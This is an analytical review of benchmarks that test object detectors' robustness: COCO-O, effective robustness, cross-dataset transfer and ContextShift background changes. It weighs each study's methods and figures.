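Becker and colleagues' initial objection applies to the finding about colour. Colour faults may do great harm because detectors rely on colour, or because one of the faults has very strong settings. In Becker and colleagues' measurements, the white-balance fault is mild, with an LPIPS of 0.066 at level 1 and 0.104 at level 5. The colour-space fault's LPIPS rises from 0.259 to 0.757, which is higher than that of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. They wrote their own versions of the faults from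 the published descriptions, so these measurements are only a rough guide to the original images.

Liu and colleagues also recommend one-stage detectors for systems that have to work in several kinds of setting, but they tested only twelve detectors, which is few for such advice. Detectors of different kinds usually also differ in backbone and training, and comparisons by Michaelis and colleagues and by Pathak and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters more than the rest of the design. The results were difficult to check at first because the site lacked the storage space to offer more than three of the sixteen sets of COCO images for download.

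Self-driving cars often combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a fault can affect either sensor or the alignment between them. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, built from three driving datasets to test detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Their 27 corruptions cover weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to the objects themselves and misalignment, again at five levels each. Such a test is less meaningful if a detector has trained on the same corruptions. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that under fog and snow in KITTI-C, their detector RoboDistill finds cars with an AP of 86.7 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for an earlier detector, LoGoNet.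 But they first trained RoboDistill's image network to restore driving images damaged by the benchmark's corruptions, at all five levels, so its lead partly reflects that training.

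## COCO-O: drawings, tattoos and bad weather

COCO-C and COCO-Degradation start from COCO's own photographs, so almost every corruption leaves the objects' shapes, poses and surroundings unchanged. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses pictures found by searching the internet that already looked different from COCO's, such as cartoons, tattoos, origami and scenes in fog. The test set has 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled boxes. It keeps COCO's 80 categories and scoring method, so researchers can test any COCO detector without modifying it.

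Mao and colleagues collected new pictures rather than editing existing ones for two reasons. A program can add haze or noise to a photograph, but it can't easily change an object's pose or shape. Editing also leaves artefacts that natural images do not contain.

Collected pictures have the drawback of lacking clean originals. In COCO-C, the sharp and the blurred photograph show the same three dogs, so the difference in score comes almost entirely from the blur. A sketch in COCO-O differs from a COCO photograph in style, but it may also differ in the number and size of its objects and in their surroundings. ContextShift, covered in the next section, changes only the surroundings. The labelling may also differ, since Mao and colleagues do not describe who drew the boxes or what instructions they followed. On COCO, changing the labelling style can shift a score by about two points.

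### The six domains

As with COCO, searches for one object mostly returned iconic images, so Mao and colleagues searched for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car". They limited the number of images taken from each search to keep the categories balanced. When a combination such as "fog + bowl + tv" returned few images, they tried several search engines.

| Domain | Contents | Images | Boxes | Boxes per image | Faster R-CNN AP |
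|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain, snow, fog | 961 | 4,509 | 4.7 | 25.1 |
| Painting | mostly watercolours | 954 | 4,879 | 5.1 | 23.3 |
| Handmade objects | origami, toys, sculptures | 961 | 3,266 | 3.4 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 2D and 3D animation | 1,996 | 8,774 | 4.4 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | drawings on skin | 918 | 1,489 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | line drawings | 992 | 3,707 | 3.7 | 9.8 |

The domains form a scale, from pictures that keep nearly all of an object's detail to drawings without colour or texture. The scores of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone follow exactly the order Mao and colleagues intended. But with a stronger backbone, PVTv2, the same detector does better on sketches (16.3) than on tattoos (13.0), perhaps because a tattoo bends with the body.

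A detector's COCO-O score is the plain average of its six domain scores, so the 918 tattoo images count as much as the 1,996 cartoons. Faster R-CNN averages 16.4 AP, 44 percent of its 37.4 AP on COCO. In the COCO-C test, it kept 50 percent of its AP on clean images.

Part of the loss on drawings may come from disagreement about what counts as an object. Mao and colleagues expect a detector to label the cartoon heroines of *The Powerpuff Girls* as people, and list them among the cases that most detectors miss. But reviewers of COCO flagged some "person" labels as possible errors because they were on pictures of people that appeared within the photographs. A detector that misses a drawn girl may have failed to recognise her, or it may have learned to apply "person" only to real people.

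### OOD-CV and Clipart1k

Two smaller sets of collected images test detectors built for PASCAL VOC's categories. OOD-CV has 2,632 images of 10 categories under five kinds of shift, and Clipart1k has 1,000 pieces of clip art covering all 20 PASCAL VOC categories. According to Mao and colleagues' figures, detectors lose 26.6 percent of their score on OOD-CV and 59.8 percent on Clipart1k, compared with 55.7 percent for Faster R-CNN on COCO-O. Because the category lists and training sets differ, these percentages don't show which set is hardest. COCO-O's main advantage is breadth, with 80 categories and six kinds of picture.

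Mao and colleagues also measured how far each set lies from ordinary photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the feature statistics of two image collections, and a larger value means they look less alike. COCO-O scores 132, Clipart1k 148, OOD-CV 91 and COCO-C only 41. Yet a detector still loses about half its AP on COCO-C, so FID, like PSNR, is a poor guide to how much a change in the images will lower AP.

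Researchers still use the older art collections. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) reports that Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC scores 26.5 on comics. The paper lists 20 categories, but the Comic2k set in Mao and colleagues' comparison has six, so the two tests may not be the same.

### Effective robustness

A detector with a higher COCO score usually does better on COCO-O too. To separate this general improvement from robustness, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to 11 older detectors and measured how far each detector lies above or below it:

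effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO, so the line predicts 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.8 on COCO-O. It actually scores 16.4, so its effective robustness is −0.4. DETR uses a transformer to predict all its boxes directly, without the predefined candidate boxes of Faster R-CNN. It scores 42.0 on COCO, so the line predicts 18.9 on COCO-O, but it scores only 17.1, an effective robustness of −1.8. DETR scores higher than Faster R-CNN on both sets, but its lead shrinks from 4.6 points on COCO to 0.7 on COCO-O, where the line predicts a lead of 2.1.

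The line passes through zero, so a detector has positive effective robustness whenever it keeps more than 45 percent of its COCO score. Effective robustness is therefore close to the relative score used with COCO-C, but is expressed in points.

Mao and colleagues found it frustrating that most of the older detectors had made no great progress in robustness. For most of them, from SSD (29.5 AP on COCO) to Hybrid Task Cascade with a ResNet-50 backbone (42.3 AP), effective robustness is within about half a point of zero. This is partly because the line was fitted to detectors of this kind. Still, these detectors do lie close to a single line, so years of work on COCO improved COCO-O scores by roughly as much as the higher COCO scores would predict.

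### Backbones, heads and training methods

Mao and colleagues changed one part of Faster R-CNN at a time. The neck, which combines features from several scales, sits between the backbone and the head.

| Change to Faster R-CNN | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 | 21.0 |
| Backbone: ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.4 | 20.3 |
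| Backbone: Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.9 | 21.4 |
| Backbone: PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 | 20.7 |
| Neck: NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.0 | 22.9 |
| Head: Cascade | 40.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Head: Double Head | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.6 | 21.4 |

Their conclusion that the backbone matters most agrees with what Michaelis and colleagues found for artificial corruptions. In both tests, better backbones barely change the number of points lost. They still raise effective robustness, because a point gained on both COCO and COCO-O adds 0.55 to it.

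Transformers helped when used as backbones (Swin-T and PVTv2), but not when used to predict boxes, as in DETR. Deformable DETR, a later version, also fell below the line, at −1.5. Mao and colleagues suspect, but don't establish, that these detectors learn rules for locating objects that depend too much on the training images, whereas Faster R-CNN uses rules that people designed. Training length could also play a part, because the original DETR needs unusually long training, and in a separate experiment they found that longer training raised COCO scores without making detectors more robust. DETR's design doesn't prevent robustness, since several of the best detectors on COCO-O today descend from it, although they use much larger backbones and more training data.

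Mao and colleagues tested data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, by retraining the small detector YOLOX-S without one technique at a time. Removing MixUp, which blends two training images into one, lowered the COCO-O score the most, from 19.8 to 17.7. Random colour changes added 0.3 points. Training on stylised images, the method that helped on COCO-C, raised Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4 but lowered its COCO score from 37.4 to 36.1. The gain is less surprising here than on noise or blur, because stylised images are repainted to look like paintings and so resemble part of COCO-O.

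Pre-training had mixed effects. A Faster R-CNN scored 16.1 on COCO-O when trained from scratch and 16.4 after the usual ImageNet pre-training. Mao and colleagues count the difference as an improvement in robustness, but different training runs could easily produce a 0.3-point gap. Pre-training the backbone on the larger ImageNet-21K helped more, raising the score to 18.7. Pre-training with SwAV, a method that learns from unlabelled images, raised the COCO score to 38.6 but lowered the COCO-O score to 15.5. Pre-training the whole detector on Objects365, a detection dataset with 365 categories, added 4.7 points on COCO and 2.9 on COCO-O.

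### Large models and extra data in 2023

Mao and colleagues also tested 53 strong detectors from the COCO leaderboard at the time. EVA, a model with about a billion parameters, led with 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O. They concluded that scaling up models and data was the most effective way to improve robustness.

Comparing detectors with nearly equal COCO scores tests this conclusion without relying on the trend line:

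| Detector | Extra training data | COCO AP | COCO-O AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, Swin-B | no | 51.9 | 25.5 |
| YOLOX-X | no | 51.1 | 30.3 |
| GLIP-L | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| ViTDet, ViT-H | no | 58.7 | 34.3 |
| ViT-Adapter, BEiTv2-L | yes | 58.8 | 34.3 |
| DINO, Swin-L | yes | 58.5 | 42.1 |

GLIP-L, which was trained on large collections of images with text, scores almost 18 points higher on COCO-O than YOLOX-X, although the two are level on COCO. This is strong evidence that a COCO score alone is a poor predictor of how well a detector handles other styles. But extra data did not always help. ViT-Adapter used some and did no better than ViTDet, which used only COCO and standard ImageNet data. The kind of data and the way a model learns from it seem to matter as well as the amount.

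### Detectors without a drop

By 2025 the best detectors scored as well on COCO-O as on COCO. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 65.6 AP on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O for its frozen backbone with a Plain-DETR head. The head has about 100 million parameters and was trained on Objects365 and then on COCO.

The table below also includes open-vocabulary detectors. *SAM 3* (2025) reports the scores for both versions of OWLv2 and for the SAM 3 model, which outlines every object that matches a short phrase. *WeDetect* (2025) reports the scores for YOLO-World, DetCLIPv3 and WeDetect, and *DINOv3* reports the rest.

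| Detector | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.8 |
| PEspatial, DETA | 65.3 | 64.0 | +34.7 |
| EVA-02, Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 | +34.3 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | +30.3 |
| DetCLIPv3, large | 48.5 | 48.8 | +27.0 |
| WeDetect, large | 54.5 | 47.0 | +22.5 |
| YOLO-World, large | 44.9 | 32.5 | +12.3 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 | +25.2 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | +3.2 |

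Scores for the same detector can differ between papers. For the large version of LLMDet, *WeDetect* lists 59.2 on COCO and 53.2 on COCO-O, while *SAM 3* lists 55.6 and 49.8. In both papers, the COCO-O score is about 90 percent of the COCO score, so the difference affects the detector's rank more than its apparent robustness.

The newer results also show that detectors with the same backbone can keep very different shares of their COCO scores. Among five open-vocabulary detectors in *WeDetect*'s comparison that use the small backbone Swin-T, GLIP keeps 63 percent, LLMDet 65, MM-GDINO 67, Grounding DINO 78 and DetCLIPv3 82. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones were about equally robust to blur and pixelation. Robustness to unfamiliar styles, by contrast, seems to depend more on other differences between detectors, and training data is the obvious candidate. Training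 on COCO also affects these shares, because it raises the COCO score used as the denominator.

DINOv3 keeps 101 percent of its COCO score on COCO-O, which includes drawings. On the damaged photographs of COCO-C, it keeps about 84 percent in Chen and colleagues' tests. Faster R-CNN kept more of its score on COCO-C than on COCO-O. A detector's robustness to styles can therefore improve much faster than its robustness to blur.

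### Fewer objects per image

COCO-O has 3.9 boxes per image, about half of COCO's 7.7, so its scenes may be simpler. If they are, a detector unaffected by style should score higher on COCO-O than on COCO. A detector with a score of 101 percent, which does about equally well on both, may therefore still detect objects less well in drawings than in equally simple photographs.

COCO-O's share of images with only one object is about 5 percentage points higher than COCO's. To test whether this affects scores, Mao and colleagues randomly deleted such images from COCO-O until their share fell from 24 to 18 percent, then scored two detectors again. Faster R-CNN's score stayed between 16.3 and 16.5, and RetinaNet's between 16.4 and 16.6. The team concluded that the extra single-object images make a negligible difference.

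The experiment supports that narrow conclusion, but it barely changes the density of the test set. Deleting enough single-object images to reduce their share to 18 percent raises the average from 3.9 to about 4.2 boxes per image. To match the density of the two datasets, Mao and colleagues would have needed many more crowded drawings, or a subset of COCO photographs with as few objects as COCO-O. They also ran the check on two older detectors that score poorly on COCO-O regardless of the scene, but the question matters most for detectors that recognise the styles well.

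Pathak and colleagues argue that ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller detection datasets, can make detectors look more robust than they are because its objects are large and isolated. Within COCO-O, however, style clearly affects Faster R-CNN's score more than object density does. Tattoo images have the fewest objects and nearly the lowest score, while paintings have the most objects and the second-highest score.

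Test set size may add to the effect. AP tends to fall as a test set grows, and each COCO-O domain has between 918 and 1,996 images, compared with 5,000 in val2017.

### Drawings in the training data

Mao and colleagues warned in 2023 that large models might do well on COCO-O because their training data already included similar pictures. A training set of billions of web images probably includes millions of drawings, while a COCO detector with an ImageNet backbone has been trained on few.

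In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured this for CLIP, an image classifier that learns from captioned images and serves as the backbone of many newer systems. They studied LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million image-caption pairs with near-duplicates removed. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand, then trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. Under strict settings, which leave doubtful images unclassified, at least 7.9 percent of LAION-200M (about 16 million images) are renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet.

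When researchers trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it performed noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the full mixture. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise therefore came from training on those styles. Removing every image very similar to the test images does not solve the problem. After researchers did this to an earlier version of the collection, at least 6.4 percent of the remaining images were still renditions.

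These experiments concern classification, and no one has shown how much of DINOv3's COCO-O score depends on drawings in its training data. Still, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results make exposure to such images the most likely explanation for a good part of the score, at least for paintings, cartoons and sketches. *DINOv3* credits the robustness of the backbone's features instead. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training such a backbone without renditions and running the same detection test. The distinction matters to anyone who takes a high COCO-O score as a sign that a detector will cope with a kind of picture it has never seen, though not to someone who only needs to find objects in cartoons.

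### Problems with the trend line

Effective robustness has further weaknesses when used to compare detectors as different as Faster R-CNN and DINOv3. The 11 older detectors had moderate COCO scores, and today's best detectors score far above that range. A straight line also can't hold at every COCO score, since it predicts only 45 AP on COCO-O for a detector with a perfect 100 on COCO.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) sets out the original definition, which uses a curve with an adjustable starting point. It converts each accuracy x, as a fraction, to logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), fits a line to the converted values and converts the prediction back, so the result always stays between 0 and 100 percent.

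The choice between a straight line and a curve makes little difference to the largest gains. Fitting such a curve to 12 older detectors in Mao and colleagues' results, with COCO scores from 29.5 to 42.5, predicts about 32 AP on COCO-O for DINOv3, while the straight line predicts 29.5. Using the curve would lower DINOv3's effective robustness from 36.8 to about 34, which is still very large. Smaller values are less certain. ViTDet and several YOLO models that used no extra data have COCO scores of 57 to 59 and lie 6 to 8 points above the line. The trend may bend upwards for all strong detectors, in which case +7 is normal for a detector of that strength.

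Shi and colleagues found a deeper problem with using a single ordinary test set as the reference. They compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set made from YFCC. A model scores relatively low on a reference set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts too low a score for it on the shifted images, and its actual score looks good by comparison.

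Their remedy is to predict a model's score on shifted images from its scores on two ordinary test sets, one for each kind of training data. Under the usual method, models trained on ImageNet appeared 3.9 points more robust than expected on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a small ten-category dataset. When the prediction used both test sets, the advantage fell to 0.6 points.

COCO-O uses only COCO as its reference, so the same bias probably favours open-vocabulary detectors that did not train on COCO. OWLv2 is a possible example, with an effective robustness of +25.2 despite a modest COCO score. The version partly trained on LVIS, which labels COCO photographs, scores 7.9 points higher on COCO, but its effective robustness is only +3.2. The choice of reference can't explain the whole difference, because this version also scores 18.5 points lower on COCO-O. Training on photographs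 may have made the detector worse at drawings, though a drop this large could also be due to an evaluation error.

### Moving detectors between whole datasets

Ordinary photographs from another dataset can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as drawings do. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) trained one Faster R-CNN on each of four datasets and tested each detector on all four. COCO and Objects365 show many kinds of scene, while Cityscapes and BDD100K show only roads. When the training and test datasets differed, each detector was scored only on the categories the two datasets shared.

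| AP when tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on BDD100K | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 28.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Objects365 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| BDD100K | 13.1 | 10.3 | 29.8 | 2.5 |
| Cityscapes | 20.6 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 40.2 |

This table follows the labels in the paper, but the paper contradicts itself. Its text treats the rows as training sets and the columns as test sets, so it describes Cityscapes as the most transferable source of training data. Its conclusion says that the worst losses occur when detectors move from varied datasets to road scenes, but its abstract says the opposite. The labels and the abstract are more plausible, because Cityscapes is small and shows only streets in clear conditions, so training on it is poor preparation for images of kitchens and sports fields.

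In these results, how well a detector transfers between two datasets depends heavily on which one it was trained on. A detector trained on BDD100K, which includes night, rain and snow, scores 27.5 on Cityscapes, but one trained on Cityscapes scores only 2.5 on BDD100K. Likewise, detectors trained on Objects365 do fairly well on COCO, while those trained on COCO do badly on Objects365.

Some of the loss could come from naming, since a detector may find an object correctly but give it a name that the other dataset doesn't use. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a more lenient test that used CLIP to replace each predicted name with the closest name in the test dataset, if the two were similar enough. This raised scores by at most 3.6 points, so most of the loss remained. The size of the correction is uncertain, however, because a separate table in the paper gives 58.0 AP for the move from Objects365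 to BDD100K, where the main results give 13.2.

The grid also includes a detector trained on the same kind of images as the test, which COCO-O lacks. Faster R-CNN trained on COCO scores 13.1 on BDD100K, lower than its 16.4 on COCO-O. But the same detector trained on BDD100K itself scores only 29.8, so road scenes are hard for it even when they are familiar. The COCO-trained detector thus reaches about 44 percent of the BDD100K-trained detector's score, though the two scores don't cover exactly the same categories. COCO-O has no training set, so its results don't show what Faster R-CNN would score on tattoos after training on thousands of them, or how much of its 56 percent loss comes from unfamiliar styles rather than from pictures that are hard in themselves.

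## ContextShift: changing an object's surroundings

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around in small steps. Faster R-CNN with a NASNet backbone, a strong detector at the time, missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. The detector also missed a cup and some books that it had found before the elephant was added, and it changed a chair's label to "couch".

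COCO has a separate mask for every object, so researchers can keep an object and replace its surroundings, or add a new object nearby and score the ones that were already there. Some one-label datasets also have masks, but only for the single target, so researchers can't use them to see what happens to the other objects in a scene.

To measure how common such effects are, Rosenfeld and colleagues slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. Under a lenient matching rule, the detections of the original objects changed at 20.6 percent of positions, often because the pasted object covered something. Among positions where it covered none of the objects detected before, detections changed at only 4.5 percent. Pasted objects can therefore affect the detection of objects they don't cover, but much less often than one would guess from the living-room pictures.

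They offer several explanations. Most detectors delete a box that overlaps a more confident one, so when one box disappears, another can reappear and cause further changes. A detector's features for an object also include pixels from around it. In one test, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a half-hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat corrected it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

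Unfamiliar combinations such as elephants and books can't fully explain the errors, because similar ones appeared when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph. They also suspected that the sharp edges left by pasting contributed to the errors, a problem for all later tests of this kind.

### How ContextShift alters a photograph

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark, using the 4,952 images in val2017 with labelled objects. It either changes one object within its own scene or keeps the objects and replaces the background. The table gives averages over five detectors. The last column shows the average AP50 across the strengths of each change, as a share of the AP50 on the unaltered images.

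| Change | Source images | Change in missed objects | AP50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate one object | 1,582 | +93.5% | 57% |
| Shrink one object | 4,952 | +106.2% | 81% |
| Enlarge one object | 1,376 | −8.5% | 105% |
| Move one object | 1,355 | +16.4% | 94% |
| Solid-colour background | 4,952 | +13.3% | 95% |
| Smooth colour gradient | 4,952 | +19.6% | 91% |
| Soft, cloudy noise | 4,952 | +32.4% | 82% |
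| New natural background | 4,952 | +46.2% | 80% |

(The paper's own summary prints the figure for moved objects as −16.4, but its results for the individual detectors average +16.4.)

Zlotnikov and colleagues describe all of these changes as context manipulations, which is too broad. Shrinking an object removes detail, and an upside-down bus looks unusual against any background. Moving an object or replacing its background tests context better, because neither changes the object's size or orientation.

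The labels stay valid because the program that transforms an object also recalculates its box. A second program fills the hole the object leaves. The researchers excluded cases in which a rotated or enlarged object would leave the frame or overlap a labelled neighbour. The natural backgrounds come from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers used only backgrounds with no detectable objects, because any such objects would be unlabelled.

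Each object appears on 30 natural backgrounds, which range from unlikely to typical for its category. The measure of fit is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a scene occur together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI = log₂[P(object and scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log₂ P(object and scene)

Suppose 10 percent of photographs contain a dog, 5 percent show a park and 2 percent show both. If the two were independent, 0.5 percent would show both, so the NPMI is log₂(4) / −log₂(0.02) = 2 / 5.64, or 0.35. NPMI ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two occur together as often as chance predicts. Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these frequencies by running YOLO-World on about 1.8 million Places365 images. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

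### Missed objects and predictions per image

Besides AP50, Zlotnikov and colleagues report missed objects and predictions per image at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25. A missed object is a labelled object with no matching box above the threshold. Predictions per image is the number of boxes above the threshold, correct or not. The next table gives the results for natural backgrounds, scored on one randomly chosen object per image.

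| Detector | AP50 kept | Missed objects | False positives | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 92% | +23.5% | −15.8% | −13.2% |
| Deformable DETR | 75% | +27.1% | −18.0% | −19.2% |
| RF-DETR-L | 75% | +51.4% | −16.9% | −18.2% |
| D-FINE-L | 79% | +57.0% | −19.5% | −18.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 78% | +71.8% | −23.5% | −21.7% |

On COCO-O, the same five detectors lose between 49.6 and 50.8 percent of their AP. Judged by that loss they are equally robust, yet the increase in missed objects is three times as large for Faster R-CNN as for YOLO26M. (Zlotnikov and colleagues probably scored COCO-O somewhat differently from its creators, whose results imply a loss of more than 55 percent for Deformable DETR.)

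The paper calls the pattern in the table "prediction suppression". The detectors miss more objects and draw fewer boxes overall, while false positives stay level or fall. A detector that confused objects with one another would produce more false positives.

AP can hide this pattern because fewer false positives partly make up for the missed objects. Suppose a photograph shows five dogs, and a detector's most confident box is on a bush, followed by four correct boxes on dogs. Precision rises to 4/5 at the fourth dog, and interpolation applies that value to the earlier dogs too, so AP50 is 0.8 (precision) × 0.8 (recall) = 0.64. On a new background without the bush, the detector finds three dogs and draws no other boxes, so AP50 is 0.60. The score falls by only about 6 percent, although the detector now misses two dogs instead of one.

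The example also shows a weakness in counting predictions, which makes the number of missed objects the more trustworthy measure. Replacing the background removed the bush, and would also remove any real objects that COCO's annotators had overlooked. Since the new backgrounds contain no detectable objects, even a perfect detector might draw fewer boxes after the change. With solid-colour backgrounds, YOLO26M drew 9 percent fewer boxes, which Zlotnikov and colleagues count as suppression. But it also missed slightly fewer objects and its AP50 rose by 5 percent, so the drop came mostly from making fewer mistakes.

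Even that number can mislead, because each percentage is relative to the detector's own misses on clean images. Five extra misses are an increase of 50 percent for a detector that missed 10 objects before, but only 12.5 percent for one that missed 40. The paper's most striking figure, an increase of 227 percent for Faster R-CNN, comes from a separate test on 1,079 images with a single object each. The detector kept 89 percent of its AP50 in that test, more than the 78 percent in the table above. For YOLO26M, missed objects increased by 159 percent in the single-object test and 23.5 percent in the other, although it kept almost the same share of AP50 in both. Detectors probably miss few isolated objects on clean images, so a few more misses produce a large percentage increase. For the same reason, the range from 23.5 to 71.8 percent doesn't prove that Faster R-CNN is three times as sensitive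 to context as YOLO26M. It would be fairer to compare misses per 100 objects before and after the change.

### No box, or a box with low confidence?

A missed object may have no box, or it may have a good box whose confidence has fallen below 0.25. In the second case, lowering the threshold would recover the object. To distinguish these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for any box that overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and had a confidence of at least 0.01.

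The share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5 percent on the natural backgrounds that fitted the objects least. Where a box existed both before and after the change, its confidence fell by only 3.3 percent on average. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but a substantial gap remained. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that changing the context mainly prevents detectors from proposing a box.

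The evidence supports this reasonably well for natural backgrounds, but "no box" may mean a box with a confidence below 0.01, because DETR-type detectors always produce a fixed number of boxes, most with very low confidence. The evidence is weaker for the other changes. Soft noise reduced the share of objects with a box by 8.4 percent and confidence by 6.3 percent, and solid colours reduced the two about equally.

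If the boxes exist, a user can recover them by lowering the threshold, but this will also produce more false alarms. Otherwise, only a different detector or different training will help.

### Is the detector reacting to the pasting?

An object cut from one photograph and pasted into another may have hard edges, light from the wrong direction or an impossible size. A detector that misses it may be reacting to these flaws instead of the new surroundings. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that detectors trained on crudely pasted objects performed poorly, and that training on several versions of each image with different edge blending raised AP by 8 points.

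ContextShift normally trims a pixel from the object's outline, softens the edge, adjusts the object's brightness by up to 15 percent and blurs it slightly. To test the effect of these steps, Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the single-object test with five settings, from raw pasting to much stronger smoothing. The drop in performance varied in size, but the curve relating performance to NPMI kept its general shape, so hard edges alone are unlikely to cause the pattern. None of the settings corrects the object's size, perspective or direction of light, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of these factors.

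The paper also ranks the backgrounds by two other measures. One compares the spelling of the object's and scene's names, so it contains no visual information. Missed objects still rose by 40 to 126 percent with this measure, which the paper presents as proof that the effect doesn't depend on NPMI, but pasting artefacts would produce the same result. The other measure is the raw frequency with which object and scene appear together. With it, three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the original images. The average drop in performance evidently depends a good deal on which backgrounds a test uses.

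Zlotnikov and colleagues left out the two most useful controls, which are pasting a cut-out object back onto its own background and pasting it onto a different background of the same kind. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) included the second control in a test of image classifiers on nine broad ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 classified 96.2 percent of the original images correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.3 percent when the object appeared on a background from another image of its own class, and to 76.3 percent when the background came from a random class. Only 6 of the 20 points lost were due to the wrong kind of background. The rest came from cutting, pasting and swapping one suitable background for another. If detectors behave similarly, ContextShift considerably overstates the effect of context.

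The closest substitute in ContextShift is the test that moves an object within its own photograph. It also requires cutting and pasting the object, but the scene and its lighting stay the same.

| Detector | Missed objects, object moved | Missed objects, new natural background |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | −0.2% | +23.5% |
| Deformable DETR | +8.9% | +27.1% |
| RF-DETR-L | +12.0% | +51.4% |
| D-FINE-L | +20.7% | +57.0% |
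| Faster R-CNN | +40.7% | +71.8% |

A new background harms every detector more than moving the object does, so pasting alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect. For Faster R-CNN, though, it could explain more than half. The comparison is rough because the moved objects come from a smaller set of images, those with free space around the object, and because their position also changes. It also can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar background from that of mismatched lighting. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids that problem by rendering whole scenes in a 3D engine, with mugs that float in the air or appear beside objects they rarely appear with, but rendered rooms look different from photographs.

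### Does a fitting background help?

In ContextShift, detectors did best at an NPMI near 0 and worse at both extremes, including on backgrounds where the object usually appears. The share of objects with a usable box fell by 22.5 percent on the least fitting fifth of backgrounds, 3.6 percent on the middle fifth and 9.9 percent on the most fitting fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a typical background creates specific expectations about size, light and position, which a pasted object then fails to meet.

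To test whether pasting caused the pattern, the study looked for the same curve in unedited COCO photographs. It used a classifier to label the scene in each photograph, then sorted 36,335 objects by how well they fitted their scene. Compared with the middle fifth, AP50 was 23 to 35 percent lower for the least fitting objects and 6 to 14 percent lower for the most fitting. This is the study's best evidence that pasting doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the groups contain different objects, and the comparison doesn't control for their size or category. Books in a library, for example, fit their scene well but are hard to detect because they are small and tightly packed.

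In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used existing ImageNet masks to place objects on 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. The accuracy of all 35 image classifiers followed a different curve, falling steadily as the new object became less like the original, by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar pairs. The decline persisted when they controlled for position, size and, in a separate sample of 30,000 images, visible edges.

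The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies measure fit differently. Bersch and colleagues used the similarity of object categories inside trained classifiers, while ContextShift uses how often objects and scenes occur together. The curve found by Bersch and colleagues also changed shape when they tried distances based on word meanings or a dictionary-like hierarchy. It seems safe to say that very unusual surroundings hurt performance, but the dip for typical surroundings is less certain.

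Camouflage is another possible reason for that dip. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector on 44 seals, each placed in 15 new settings. The detector missed 42 of the 660 seals, or 6.4 percent. Most offices and city streets caused no misses, but the detector missed 32 percent of the seals on beaches and 18 percent of those on rocks, where sand and stone hid their features. This also shows that not every detector depends heavily on context, although a detector trained to find a single kind of animal has an easier task than one with 80 categories.

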